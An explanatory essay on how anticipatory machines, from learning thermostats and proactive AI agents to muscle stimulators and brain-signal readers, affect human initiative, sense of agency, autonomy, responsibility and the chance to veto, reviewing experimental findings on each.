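# Human agency when automated systems act before people do

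## What it means for a machine to act before a person does

An ordinary thermostat switches the heating on when the room falls below the temperature set on its dial. A newer kind records the times when its owner comes home and turns up the dial, then starts the heating half an hour before the owner is next likely to do this. Unlike the ordinary thermostat, it acts on something its owner has not yet done.

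The older kind of control is reactive. It responds to something a person has already done, in this case setting a dial. Anticipatory control acts on a prediction of what a person will do, before the person does it. Its lead time is the interval between the machine's action and the time the person would have acted, here half an hour. Researchers who study AI assistants mostly call such systems "proactive". *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) defines proactivity as anticipatory behaviour that meets a user's needs without an explicit request. "Control" is the broader term, since it also covers brakes and muscle stimulators, which are not assistants.

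A device can act without a command and still not be anticipatory. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) uses the example of an old thermostat. Its fixed threshold determines in advance whether, when and how it will act, so the heating is neither commanded nor proactive. A timer set to warm the house at half past five, before anyone arrives, is not anticipatory either, because the owner predicted when heat would be needed.

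### The control loop

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes any working system of control as a loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, an idea with roots in the cybernetics of the 1940s and 1950s. Each round of sensing includes checking what the last intervention changed. Anticipatory control adds a prediction between sensing and decision-making. The loop in the learning thermostat runs as follows.

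1. Sense: the thermostat logs the room temperature, each turn of the dial and perhaps the position of the owner's phone.
2. Predict: from the log it estimates how likely the owner is to be home, and to want heat, at six.
3. Choose: it compares the cost of heating an empty house with the cost of leaving an occupied one cold.
4. Act: the heating comes on at half past five.
5. Correct: if the owner turns the dial down on arrival, the thermostat changes its estimate for the next day.

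In the choosing step, a system can do well by acting on a prediction that is probably wrong. Suppose that heating an empty house wastes €1 of gas and that the owner would pay €3 to avoid a cold one. If *p* is the probability that the owner comes home at six, heating early is worthwhile on average when 3*p* > 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above one quarter. Near that threshold, the house will be empty about three out of every four times the thermostat heats it early. Each of those evenings is a false positive, a case in which the system acts on a prediction that would not have come true. How often false positives happen depends on the two amounts as well as on the quality of the prediction, and the manufacturer, rather than the owner, may well set those amounts.

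For AI agents, programs that carry out tasks of several steps by themselves, Oh and colleagues write the loop as three short equations:

$$z_t = R(c_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid z_t, c_t), \qquad c_{t+1} = U(c_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$$

Here *c* is the agent's full record at step *t*, and *R* turns that record into *z*, a representation of the user and the surroundings. The rule *π* selects an action *a*, which may be to do nothing. *U* then updates the record with the action and new observations *o*, including the user's feedback. The equations do not require the agent to receive a request before it selects an action.

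A machine that acts first does so at the point where the person used to decide what to do. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) distinguishes robots by the information they have. A reactive robot has both the person's goal and the way the person will pursue it. A collaborating robot has the goal but must infer how the person will pursue it. A robot that gives unprompted help has neither, and must infer what would be worth doing from the present situation and the history so far. Its estimate replaces the person's goal as the starting point, and the person comes in at the end to make corrections.

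Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they count changing those goals later as part of it. By that standard, the owner of a learning thermostat gains some control and loses some, because the house is warm more reliably but the owner chooses the temperature less often.

Correction is also a weaker signal than a decision. The log records nothing whether the owner enjoys the warmth or has not noticed it. Once the house is always warm by six, nobody touches the dial at that hour, so the log no longer shows what the owner would have done unaided. The source of the prediction also matters. Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *The New Social Image*, cite a distinction between explicit anticipation, which rests on preferences the user has stated, and implicit anticipation, which rests on data the system gathers, such as eye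 gaze or movement. People can usually see why a system acted on something they told it, but they may not know that a pattern in implicit data exists, which makes it hard to dispute.

### Four uses of a prediction

*Proactive Systems in HCI and AI* (Zargham, Ferguson et al., 2026) criticizes researchers and designers for applying the word "proactive" to simple reminders and recommendations as well as to systems that anticipate a goal and act on it. The criticism is fair, because systems can treat a person very differently based on the same prediction. The table uses the example of a prediction that the owner will be home at six.

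| Use of the prediction | What the system does | What happens if the owner does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Sends a message suggesting that the owner switch the heating on | The house stays cold |
| Prepare | Warms the water in the boiler but sends none to the radiators | The house stays cold, but will heat quickly on request |
| Act unless stopped | Announces that heating will start in ten minutes | The house heats |
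| Act with no possible stop | Starts the heating with no notice and no override | The house heats, as it would whatever the owner did |

Silence counts as a no when a machine only prepares an action, but as a yes when the machine will act unless stopped. The ten minutes are a veto window, the time in which a person can still stop an action that they or a machine have begun to prepare. The owner has a veto window only if they know that the heating is about to start and have some way of stopping it. An owner who is asleep on a plane therefore has no veto window, even if the thermostat sends a message.

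Engineers have sorted automation in this way for decades. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, reprints the ten levels that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978. At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the human approves, at level 6 it allows the human a limited time to veto, and at level 10 it ignores the human. Oh and colleagues use only three depths of intervention, which are prepare, suggest and execute. Their "execute" covers any action without further confirmation, whether or not the user could still stop it, and that difference is too important to leave out when discussing agency. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) adds that a system may also stay silent or ask a question, and that a good one compares the value of stepping in with the value of staying silent.

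Some actions leave no room for a veto by their nature. Shneiderman's examples include airbags and implanted defibrillators, where a human has no time to intervene, and where he therefore asks for very careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use. (An airbag reacts to a crash already under way, so it is fast without being anticipatory.)

### Five things that can come apart

When a person switches on a light, several things are true: they started the action, felt it as their own, had a reason for it, can answer for it, and would have stayed in the dark if they had chosen to. A machine that acts first can remove one of these and leave the rest, which is why using the one word "agency" for all of them causes so much confusion. An example of each helps to tell them apart.

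Initiative is starting an action oneself, as opposed to accepting, correcting or stopping one already begun. Suppose an assistant program drafts a birthday message to Anna's brother and shows it to her. She thinks it over, rewrites half of it and sends it. She feels that she sent it, and she had her own reasons for doing so. She would deserve the blame for a tactless joke in it, and she could have stopped it from going out. But she did not start it, and without the draft she might have forgotten the birthday.

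Sense of agency is the feeling that "I did this", which a person can have or lack regardless of what actually caused the event. For example, a man writes an email late at night, schedules it for eight the next morning, and has forgotten about it by breakfast. When he sees the notice that it was sent, it feels like something that happened to him. Yet he started the process, intended the email to go out, could have cancelled it, and is still responsible for it.

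Autonomy here means governing one's actions by reasons and values one accepts as one's own. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, distinguish it from the functional autonomy of a robot vacuum cleaner, which merely runs without outside control, and from the sense of being autonomous, which can be mistaken. Its opposite is heteronomy, or rule by something other than oneself. Following Kant, they count both blind obedience and acting on whims without caring whether one ought to as forms of heteronomy. So a woman who has resolved to save money, but buys shoes at midnight on an impulse she does not endorse, lacks autonomy in that act. She still started the act, felt it was her own, and intended to place the order. She is also rightly responsible for the bill, because she has the capacity to govern herself even when she does not exercise it. Small interferences,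 such as having to stop at a red light (an example Laitinen and Sahlgren borrow from Charles Taylor), hardly affect a person's autonomy.

A person is responsible for an outcome if they can fairly be praised, blamed or held liable for it. The philosopher John Danaher notes in *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency* (2017) that an account of moral agency going back to Aristotle makes responsibility depend on control and knowledge. A person can lack the knowledge and still be the one who decides and acts. For example, a nurse may decide, for good reasons, to give a patient an injection, but the manufacturer has mislabelled the vial and the patient falls ill. The decision and the act were hers, and the illness would not have happened without them, but nobody can fairly blame her for it because she didn't know the label was wrong.

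Responsiveness is how much what happens depends on what the person intends, and researchers can quantify it. It is different from reasons-responsiveness, a term from the philosophy of free will. Suppose a tenant turns up her heating at six because she is cold. Unknown to her, the landlord's central system, which she cannot override, would have switched it on a moment later if she had left the dial alone. The flat was going to be warm whatever she intended. Still, she warmed it herself, for her own reasons, and felt herself do it. If heating the flat that evening was wasteful, it seems fair to blame her, though philosophers have argued for decades over whether that judgement is right.

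### People who only consent, and the reply from delegation

The general worry about anticipatory control is first about initiative, because if machines begin more and more of what people do, a person's part shrinks to correcting and consenting. Danaher's version relies on the distinction between a moral agent, who takes responsibility for actions, and a moral patient, who receives benefits from others. He fears that the capacity for agency, like a muscle, will waste without use, though he does not think machines can take away people's status as agents. He imagines an official whose software recommends refusing someone welfare on suspicion of fraud. If the official does not understand the recommendation and cannot second-guess it, the official still makes the decision in a minimal sense, but is little more than a "rubber stamp".

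Users of AI agents now describe something similar in their own work. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) collect accounts of people who approve one prompt after another until they stop paying attention to what they approve. They connect this to an irony Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983, that the more an automated system does, the less practice and awareness its operator has when the system needs help. The operator can still veto an action but is no longer equipped to judge when to do so. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) makes the related point that having the final say over whether to use something an AI has produced does not by itself give a person control over the action it carries out. *Unmitigated?* (2026), on how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, includes a category for the loss of human agency and autonomy, in which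 people may come to feel disempowered or lose the ability to shape a fulfilling life.

But people have always delegated. Danaher himself sets out this reply in *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants* (2018), noting that an accountant does his tax returns and an assistant books his travel, and nobody thinks him diminished by it. He builds the argument on a 1911 passage in which the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead compared acts of thought to cavalry charges, which are few and best saved for decisive moments. On this argument, mental effort is limited and trivial tasks use it up, so people should hand more of those tasks to machines. Shneiderman supports this with an argument about design, in which he rejects the assumption that more automation must mean less human control. A camera, for example, can automate a great deal and still leave its user feeling in control of the picture.

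The writer Nicholas Carr objects that the argument assumes people will spend the saved effort on something better, when relying on machines may instead weaken their ability to think hard. Danaher answers that losing a skill matters only if the loss spreads or the skill was valuable in itself. He uses his own household budgeting as an example. He was never good at it, and now that his bank's software tracks his spending, he no longer tries to keep count in his head, yet he saves more each month. He adds that people short of money or time spend much of their thought on the shortage, and that help with routine tasks could relieve them. He is less hopeful in the earlier paper. He grants there that people who lose agency in one part of life can recover it in another, but he sees machines advancing in paid work, government and private decisions at the same time, which leaves fewer places to recover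 it.

The delegation reply is strong for the accountant, because a client starts something by hiring one, but weaker for anticipatory control. *Robots That Take Initiative* recommends unprompted help because only that kind of help relieves people of the burden of delegating, yet delegating is also the last initiative they take in the arrangement. A defender can answer that the owner of a thermostat delegated once, by buying it. That answer is persuasive when the owner could foresee the sort of thing the device would do and can stop it. Danaher's robot vacuum cleaner meets these conditions. He cannot honestly tell his partner that he did the vacuuming, but he can claim the decision to buy and use the machine, and for vacuuming that seems enough. The answer has no force when a machine makes predictions on somebody else's behalf about a person who never agreed to anything.

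### From years to milliseconds

Eight cases, seven real and one imagined, show the range of ways a machine can act before a person does. Police lists name people who may commit or suffer violence over the following months or years. Personal AI agents begin errands hours or days before their users would have asked. A car can be built not to move for an impaired driver. Text suggestions appear while a writer is still choosing the words. Automatic systems in aircraft and cars take over in the last second before a collision. Brain recordings can reveal a movement shortly before the person makes it. An electrical pulse can move a person's finger a fraction of a second before the person moves it. In the imagined case, which comes from a philosopher, a controller watches a person decide and steps in only if the decision is about to go the wrong way.

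How far ahead a machine predicts an action affects both the evidence it can use and the time the person has to object. Years ahead, the person has usually formed no intention that a machine could detect, so the prediction is based on records and on the person's similarity to other people. The person has plenty of time to object if they know about the prediction. A fraction of a second ahead, the person may already be preparing the movement that the machine brings about. The prediction is then much more likely to be right, but the person has almost no time left to veto the movement.

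## Muscle stimulation that moves a finger before its owner does

A machine can act a fraction of a second before a person does by moving the person's own body. Electrical muscle stimulation does this by sending a brief current through electrodes on the skin above a muscle, which makes the muscle contract whether or not the person wants it to. The technique comes from rehabilitation medicine, where it helps people with spinal cord injuries move again. Researchers in human-computer interaction now also use it on healthy people to make them drum in time, catch a falling pen or press a camera shutter sooner than they could unaided.

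### Why a pulse can beat a tap

People take about a quarter of a second to tap a screen after a target appears, because they have to see the target, recognise it as the signal and send a command to the muscle. A computer that displays the target can skip these steps because its own program sets when the target appears. *Preemptive Action* (Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes, 2019) allows 40 ms between the computer's command and the touch on the screen. Someone who would normally tap at 280 ms will tap at 200 ms if the computer sends a pulse to the muscle 160 ms after the target appears. The paper calls this 80 ms lead the preemptive gain. The method relies on predicting that the person will tap on seeing the target, which is very likely to be right in a laboratory because the experimenters have asked the person to do so.

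Stimulation also shortens the delay between a muscle's activation and the movement it produces. A limb moves some time after electrical activity reaches the muscle, because the muscle has to turn the signal into force and the tendons and joints give a little. *Myo Action* (Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements that put this delay at 22.8 ms for voluntary contractions and 9.7 ms for stimulated ones. The paper attributes the difference to which muscle fibres are activated. The nervous system selects fibres so that people can control force finely, whereas an external current activates the weak, slow fibres and the strong, fast ones together, so force builds up sooner.

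### How early a tap can come and still feel like one's own

Kasahara and colleagues wanted to know how much muscle stimulation could speed up people's reactions before the movement stopped feeling like theirs. In their first study, 12 people each made 50 taps on a touchscreen with the ring finger, tapping as fast as they could whenever a target appeared. On every tap, the stimulator fired at a random moment between 200 ms before the target appeared and 400 ms after. Participants then rated the tap from 1 ("I did not do it") to 7 ("I did it"). Motors vibrated against the arm throughout to mask the tingle of the current, so that people could not just report whether they had felt a shock.

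When the pulse coincided with the target, ratings averaged 1.25 on a seven-point scale. When it came about 300 ms later, close to the time people tapped unaided, they averaged 6.81, but the device saved no time. The useful range was between these two timings. Ratings averaged 5.13 for taps that came up to 80 ms early and 1.89 for taps that came 160 ms early. Ratings in the 80 ms group varied widely (the standard deviation was 2.16), so many of those taps must have felt entirely voluntary and a fair number hardly voluntary at all. One participant gave a 7 to taps on which they had noticed no stimulation, although the pulse had moved the finger first on many of them.

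Kasahara and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the ratings, which they rescaled so that 0 means "I did not do it" and 1 means "I did it":

$$A = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,k(P_g - t_0)}}, \qquad k = 0.017, \quad t_0 = 77.6 \text{ ms}$$

*A* is the sense of agency and *P<sub>g</sub>* is the preemptive gain in milliseconds. The constant *t*<sub>0</sub> is the gain at which agency falls to one half, and *k* sets how steeply it falls. (The published formula has a minus sign before *k*, which would make agency rise as the device acts earlier, contrary to the published graph.) At zero gain, the exponent is 0.017 × (−77.6), or −1.32, which gives an agency of 0.79. The table applies the formula to two larger gains, and to the two participants whose constants the paper reports.

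| Preemptive gain | All participants | Participant 6 (*k* = 0.033, *t*<sub>0</sub> = 128 ms) | Participant 3 (*k* = 0.012, *t*<sub>0</sub> = 118 ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 80 ms | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| 160 ms | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.38 |

Participant 6 had a clear sense of which taps were their own and said they were always confident in their ratings. Participant 3, whose curve is much flatter, was often unsure.

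Kasahara and colleagues recommend a gain of 80 ms as the best compromise between speed and agency. Agency at that gain is 0.49, which corresponds to a rating just under 4, the middle of the scale, so the phrase "without compromising agency" in the paper's subtitle is too strong. The compromise is still useful to designers. An earlier device helped its wearer catch a pen dropped by another person. It stimulated the wearer's muscles almost as soon as a sensor on the other person's arm detected the release, and closed the hand about 190 ms sooner than the wearer would have. If the stimulation were delayed so that the hand closed only 50 ms sooner, the wearer would still catch the pen, and Kasahara and colleagues estimate that the wearer's sense of agency would rise from 0.18 to 0.65 (their formula gives slightly lower figures for both).

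Later experiments put the midpoint of the curve at a smaller gain. In *Preserving Agency During Electrical Muscle Stimulation Training Speeds up Reaction Time*, Kasahara, Takada and colleagues (2021) repeated the test on 18 people with a more precise touch sensor. They settled on a gain of 40 ms, at which 15 of the 18 still rated their agency above one half. In *Becoming a Rapid Shooter in a Game Using Embodied Electrical Muscle Stimulation*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) at Hanyang University in Seoul found an average of 46.8 ms among 13 people, though the figure varied between people. So the effect seems real, but a single setting would feel intrusive to some people and be slower than necessary for others.

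### The same pulse with and without an intention

The second study in *Preemptive Action* separates the effect of the pulse from the effect of wanting to tap. Twelve new participants made ten taps under each of four conditions.

| Condition | Instruction | Stimulation | Sense of agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemptive Action | Tap | Moves the finger; pulse 160 ms after the target | Significantly lower than sham, higher than the other two |
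| Sham | Tap | Tingles but moves nothing; pulse at 160 ms | Average 6.4 |
| Immediate stimulation | Tap | Moves the finger; pulse as the target appears | About as low as when relaxing |
| Stimulation only | Relax | Moves the finger; pulse at 160 ms | Average 1.1 |

Participants received the same pulse at the same moment whether they were trying to tap (the Preemptive Action condition) or relaxing (the stimulation-only condition), and their taps did not differ significantly in speed. Yet they felt a good deal of agency when trying to tap and almost none when relaxing. So a well-timed pulse does not produce a feeling of agency unless the person also intends to move. Kasahara and colleagues suggest that such a pulse passes unnoticed because people become aware of an intention to move only some time after the brain has begun preparing the movement, but the evidence for this delay comes from contested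 brain recordings.

Kasahara and colleagues gave participants no choice to make, because people who choose tend to justify the choice afterwards, which would have made the ratings harder to interpret. This design also meant the device could never be wrong about what a participant wanted.

### When the right response is to keep still

Outside the laboratory, people may change their minds at the last instant, as when a photographer waiting for a bird to take off decides that the picture is not worth taking. Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues tested this kind of case with a go/no-go task, in which 12 people had to tap a sensor when a green light came on and keep still when a red one did. For half of the test, participants wore a device that worked like Preemptive Action, with a pulse at a fixed delay that the experimenters had tuned to each person. The device fired on every trial, whatever the colour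 of the light.

On the red-light trials, participants rated their control over their actions at 1.5 out of 7. They responded correctly on 50.4% of all trials, about what someone would score by tapping every time. Several said they tried not to move but moved anyway. Others stopped trying, including one who let their hand go loose because the device was going to fire regardless and another who said they had stopped paying attention.

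For the other half of the test, participants wore Myo-Action, a device that acts only after the person has initiated the tap. A sensor on the forearm detects electrical activity in the muscle that bends the finger, and the device stimulates the same muscle about 0.3 ms after that activity rises. Because a stimulated contraction builds up faster than a voluntary one, the finger still taps earlier than it would unaided. In a plain reaction test without red lights, Myo-Action cut the average tap time from 198.6 to 175.3 ms.

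| Go/no-go task | Fixed-delay stimulation | Myo-Action |
|---|---|---|
| Agency when the light was green | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| Agency when the light was red | 1.5 | 6.1 |
| Correct responses | 50.4% | 89.2% |
| Average time of a green-light tap | 231.8 ms | 242.2 ms |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older device, because the experimenters' computer controlled the lights and could have withheld the pulse when the red one came on. But in ordinary use, a device that fires on a timer can't detect that a person has decided not to move, however well the timer is tuned. Even on green-light trials, where the stimulation matched what the person intended, the older device scored only 3.5. Tanaka and colleagues report that half the participants became confused about whether they or the stimulation had started the movement.

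Myo-Action solves the problem by predicting only that a muscle which has begun to contract will go on to complete a tap. The person still starts the action and so keeps the initiative, but the gain in speed is smaller. With Myo-Action, participants tapped about 16 ms sooner than in practice trials, compared with about 26 ms sooner with the fixed delay. The sensor also misfired at times, which kept accuracy below 100%, and Tanaka and colleagues have tried the device only on simple movements.

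### A nudge to the brain

Another way to leave the decision with the person is to make the brain readier to move without causing a movement. In *Primed Action*, Tanaka, Mathews and Lopes (2025) held a magnetic coil over the part of the brain that controls the hand. A strong enough pulse makes the hand twitch. They used about 80% of the minimum strength needed for a twitch and timed the pulse to coincide with the signal to press a key. The hand doesn't move unless the person also decides to press.

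Twelve people tried the magnetic pulse, muscle stimulation, and a sham pulse over a part of the brain that does not control movement. Their sense of agency was significantly higher with the magnetic pulse than with muscle stimulation, and did not differ significantly between the magnetic pulse and the sham. The gain in speed is much less certain, because the planned test found no significant difference in reaction times between the three conditions (*p* = 0.097). The figure of about 8 ms comes from an alternative analysis that also modelled variation between trials. Tanaka and colleagues expect the method to preserve agency in tasks that involve a choice, since it forces no movement, but they did not test such a task.

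Across these devices, the more time the machine saves, the less the person decides. A pulse that fires as the target appears saves over 200 ms, but people don't feel that they made the tap. A device that acts on a guess about what the person will do can save tens of milliseconds. One that waits for the person's own muscle to act can save about 20 ms, and one that only primes the brain can save perhaps 8 ms.

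### What remains after the device comes off

Stimulation could also train people to react faster without the device. Kasahara, Takada and colleagues tested this by measuring the unaided reactions of 17 people before and after short sessions of stimulated tapping. Each person trained with three pulse timings, on different days. Their unaided reactions were 8.1 ms faster after sessions in which the pulse brought the tap forward by 40 ms, 3.9 ms faster (not a significant change) after sessions with a pulse at the moment the light came on, and 0.9 ms slower after sessions with a pulse too late to help. Eight milliseconds is a small gain, though Kasahara and colleagues point out that a fast tennis serve travels half a metre in that time, and that participants had made only 30 to 60 stimulated taps.

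They conclude that feeling in control during training is the key to keeping the speed. Their results only partly support this. The 40 ms training did significantly better than the late pulses, but not significantly better than the immediate ones, which left people with little or no sense of agency. The sessions also differed in timing, and a pulse that arrives close to the natural moment of a movement might train the body better regardless of whether the movement feels like one's own.

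Effort is a possible link, judging from the interviews. Three participants said that the immediate pulses had sapped their motivation, and one wanted to give up because the device would always be faster. Another said that with the 40 ms gain they could focus better and felt motivated to improve. These remarks match those of the people who went limp in the go/no-go task. They also fit, on a small scale, Danaher's worry that the capacity for agency weakens without use, but a few comments after a few minutes of tapping are weak evidence of a lasting effect.

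### Whether a feeling of agency can be manufactured

Participants in *Preemptive Action* claimed many taps as their own when the stimulator had caused them. For pulses from 100 ms before the target to 250 ms after it, each millisecond of delay in the pulse delayed the tap by almost exactly one millisecond, and the pulse's timing accounted for 91% of the variation in the tap's timing.

A defender can reply that these people had agreed to wear the electrodes, wanted to tap, and would have made the same tap a moment later. A driver still controls a car when a motor helps to turn the wheels. On this view, the device initiated the tap but the person remained autonomous, because the tap served a reason they accepted. The person was the backup here, whereas in the case of the tenant whose landlord's heating would have come on anyway, the system was the backup.

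Whether the reply succeeds depends on what would have happened if the person had decided not to tap. The red-light trials show that, with a fixed delay, the finger would have moved anyway. Power steering does nothing until the driver turns the wheel, so the comparison fits Myo-Action much better than Preemptive Action. People using Preemptive Action kept a sense of agency that correctly reflected their wish to tap but not their inability to prevent the tap.

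There is some evidence that the feeling of agency also depends on the outcome. Tajima and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Touch is This?*, gave 15 people a version of the Stroop test, in which the word "blue" might appear in red letters and the person has to pick out either the colour or the word. Participants answered by tapping with the left or right hand while a stimulator made one hand tap too, sometimes giving the right answer and sometimes the wrong one. The screen showed at once whether the first tap was right. When the person and the machine tapped on the same side, people claimed more agency for right answers than for wrong ones, even when the timing of the pulse was the same. Since they learned the result only after the tap, they must have formed part of their judgement in hindsight, perhaps because people tend to take credit for success and blame failure on something else.

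That result has a weakness, because Tajima and colleagues counted every trial with taps on only one side as agreement. Suppose the machine tapped the wrong answer and the participant, who had been about to tap the right one, saw this and stopped. The trial would count as a shared mistake, and the participant would reasonably report little agency over it. Without stimulation, people answered correctly about 77% of the time, so such trials could be common enough to create some of the difference. The finding for open conflict, when both hands tapped, is clearer. People felt high agency if their own tap came first and low agency if the machine's did, with little in between.

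All of these results rely on self-ratings, which are easy to sway. Tajima and colleagues used the same scale as Kasahara and colleagues, but people judge each tap against the others in the same experiment, so a 4 in one study need not mean the same as a 4 in another. In *The effect of electrical muscle stimulation on intentional binding*, Nagai, Matsui and colleagues (2024) therefore tried an indirect measure. They used intentional binding, the tendency to perceive a voluntary movement and the sound it causes as closer together in time than they were. Participants watched a fast clock hand and reported when they had pressed a switch or heard the tone that followed.

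In a group of 48 people, by far the largest in this literature, the perceived time of a voluntary press shifted 36 ms towards the tone. When the stimulator produced the press, the shift was 13 ms and narrowly missed significance. Nagai and colleagues then tried stimulation at six moments during a voluntary press, with 17 new participants. Only stimulation 20 ms after the finger left the switch gave a significant shift, and the ratings did not peak at that moment. The measure also did not detect agency in the control condition, in which participants pressed the switch themselves and felt only a tingle. One significant result out of six, with a failed control, is weak support for a best moment to stimulate. Nagai and colleagues describe the second experiment's results as conflicting.

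The other experiments are also small, with 10 to 18 people each. Participants were mostly young, mostly male and mostly from the researchers' own institutions. Pedro Lopes of the University of Chicago is an author of five of the papers, though Kim and colleagues' replication suggests the basic effect does not depend on his laboratory.

With those limits, it seems a designer can create the feeling of agency, but only for a movement the person was about to make. None of these experiments produced it for an unwanted movement, where ratings fell to between 1 and 2. This is reassuring, because it means people usually notice when a machine moves them against their intentions. But they get no such warning when the machine makes a movement they intended, and a person who has never tried to stop that movement may not know that they can't.

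The same confusion affects responsibility. In *Grand Challenges around Designing Computers' Control Over Our Bodies*, a research agenda by 24 specialists, Mueller, Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues (2026) note that even subtle movement by a machine can change who people think caused the movement and who they think is responsible for it. Someone who feels they pressed a button may accept the blame when a sensor was at fault. Tajima and colleagues propose using the effect in reverse. If a learner is about to make a mistake, a device could make the same mistake slightly sooner, so that the learner blames the device and stays motivated to practise.

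## Brain recordings that reveal a movement before the person makes it

A computer can use muscle stimulators to make a person tap a target sooner than they would on their own, because the computer also decides when the target appears. When a person chooses when to move, the computer has no target to work from, so to act first it must detect some sign of the movement in the person. One such sign is the readiness potential, a slow drift of a few microvolts in the brain's electrical activity that scalp electrodes can detect a second or more before a spontaneous movement.

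### What the readiness potential means

In 1983 Benjamin Libet and his colleagues compared the start of this drift with when people felt they had decided to move. Participants watched a clock, flexed a wrist whenever they liked, and afterwards reported the clock's position at the moment they decided. *Free Will and Neuroscience* (Lavazza, 2016) recounts that the potential began about 550 ms before the movement, and that participants became aware of their intention some 350 ms later. Libet concluded that the brain starts voluntary acts unconsciously, but that people could still consciously veto an act, because they had about 150 ms before the muscles could no longer be stopped. Lavazza objects that brain activity also precedes the decision to veto, so the veto is no freer than the original decision.

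Schurger and colleagues proposed a rival account in 2012 that involves no early decision. On this account, activity in the motor areas fluctuates randomly, with a slight upward push from the instruction to move at some point. The person moves when the activity happens to cross a threshold, only 150 to 200 ms before the movement. The long climb would then be largely a product of the method. Researchers line up many recordings at the moment of movement and average backwards from it. Since every recording they keep ends with a crossing, the average has to rise towards the threshold, even if nothing in particular happened a second earlier. *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements* (2023) cautions that the evidence for random fluctuations is so far only indirect.

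If Libet was right, a machine that acts when the drift starts is carrying out a decision the brain has already made. If Schurger and colleagues are right, the machine acts before there is any decision, and the same drift may often fade without a movement. Recordings that start from movements and work backwards cannot show how often that happens, so they are little help in estimating how many false positives the machine would produce.

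The reported time of the decision is unreliable too. Lavazza describes an experiment by Banks and Isham in which a button press triggered a beep after a delay of up to 60 ms. When the beep came later, people also reported a later intention, so they must have inferred its time partly from what happened afterwards. Verbaarschot, Haselager and Farquhar (2019), in *Probing for Intentions*, compare the clock with a method that sounds a beep at random moments and asks people to hold still if they were already intending to move. The intention comes about 0.15 s before the movement in clock studies and about 1.5 s before it in beep studies. If the beep method is more accurate, people know that they intend to move for most of the time the readiness potential lasts.

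*The performance of mind* (2026) argues that Libet's participants had consciously decided to flex the wrist before the readiness potential began, and that only their awareness of the exact timing came late. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* (2021) notes that recent experiments seem to find the readiness potential before arbitrary choices but not before deliberate ones. If further experiments confirm this, a machine could use the signal to anticipate an idle button press but not a considered decision.

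### A duel against a computer

Whatever the signal means, a designer needs to know whether people can still change their minds after it appears. Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues tested this in *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements* (2015) by having people play a game against a computer that read their brain signals. Schultze-Kraft's doctoral thesis, *Brain-Computer Interfaces for Cognitive Neuroscience and Advanced Mental State Assessment* (2016), describes the experiment in detail.

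Ten people sat with their right foot beside a pedal. When a circle on the screen turned green, they had to wait two seconds and could then press the pedal whenever they liked, unless the circle turned red. They won by pressing while the circle was green and lost by pressing after it turned red.

1. The computer turned the light red at random moments while electrodes on the scalp recorded brain activity.
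2. A program learned to tell the 1.2 seconds before each person's movements from 1.2 seconds of rest.
3. Every 10 ms, the program checked the latest 1.2 seconds of activity, and it turned the light red when they looked like the run-up to a movement. Participants did not know that anything had changed.
4. The experimenters told participants that the computer was trying to predict them, and asked them to be unpredictable.

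A sensor on the calf showed when the muscle became active, which counted as the start of the movement.

| How the trial ended | Random red lights | Predictions, participants unaware | Predictions, participants told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed on green | 66.5% | 31.9% | 30.8% |
| Pressed after red | 1.2% | 19.5% | 22.8% |
| Began to move after red, then stopped | 2.2% | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| Did not move after red | 30.1% | 33.5% | 30.0% |

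The program caught people in the act far more often than chance did. Knowing about it did not help them, as they got past it about as often as before and their readiness potentials kept the same shape. (They had only about 100 movements each in which to learn, so more practice might have made a difference.)

The timing of the red lights shows when people could still stop. When they pressed the pedal in spite of a red light, the light had nearly always come after the calf muscle was already active. When they began to move and then broke off, the light had come somewhat earlier, from about 200 ms before muscle activity. People hardly ever moved after lights that came earlier than that. Schultze-Kraft could show that the program did make predictions this early, because in 40% of the trials with predictions, the computer logged its prediction and left the light green. Many of these predictions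 came more than 200 ms before the movement. So when the light did turn red that early, people must have cancelled the movement before the muscle became active.

The trials in which nobody moved after a red light are harder to interpret. Some were presumably cancelled movements and others false positives. Schultze-Kraft looked for a separate sign of preparation, a drop in certain brain rhythms that comes from different sources than the readiness potential. A program trained on this sign recognised preparation in 58.9% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. It scored 50.5% for random red lights and about 65% for trials with visible movement. At least some people had therefore been preparing to move, but 58.9% is close enough to chance that many of the trials could have been false positives. The experimenters had also set the program that predicted movements to do so as early as possible,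 which makes false positives more likely.

The 200 ms limit is much longer than the 25 to 30 ms a command takes to travel from the brain to the calf, so for most of that time a new command could still have reached the muscle. Schultze-Kraft suggests that the rest is the time a person needs to see a stop signal and act on it, which other experiments also put at around 200 ms. The limit therefore describes how late an outside warning can come, and it may not apply to someone who changes their mind unprompted. Verbaarschot and colleagues cite a limit of 130 ms from the first experiment with beeps. People who had begun to move could also sometimes keep from pressing the pedal, so the limit is not quite final. *Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control* (2024) similarly reports that people can halt a movement they have partly begun, until muscle activity or force passes a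 certain level.

### Speed in exchange for a change of mind

Suppose a machine detects a coming movement 500 ms ahead and carries it out at once. Acting this early saves time, but it also takes away the last 300 ms in which the person could have vetoed the movement in response to a warning.

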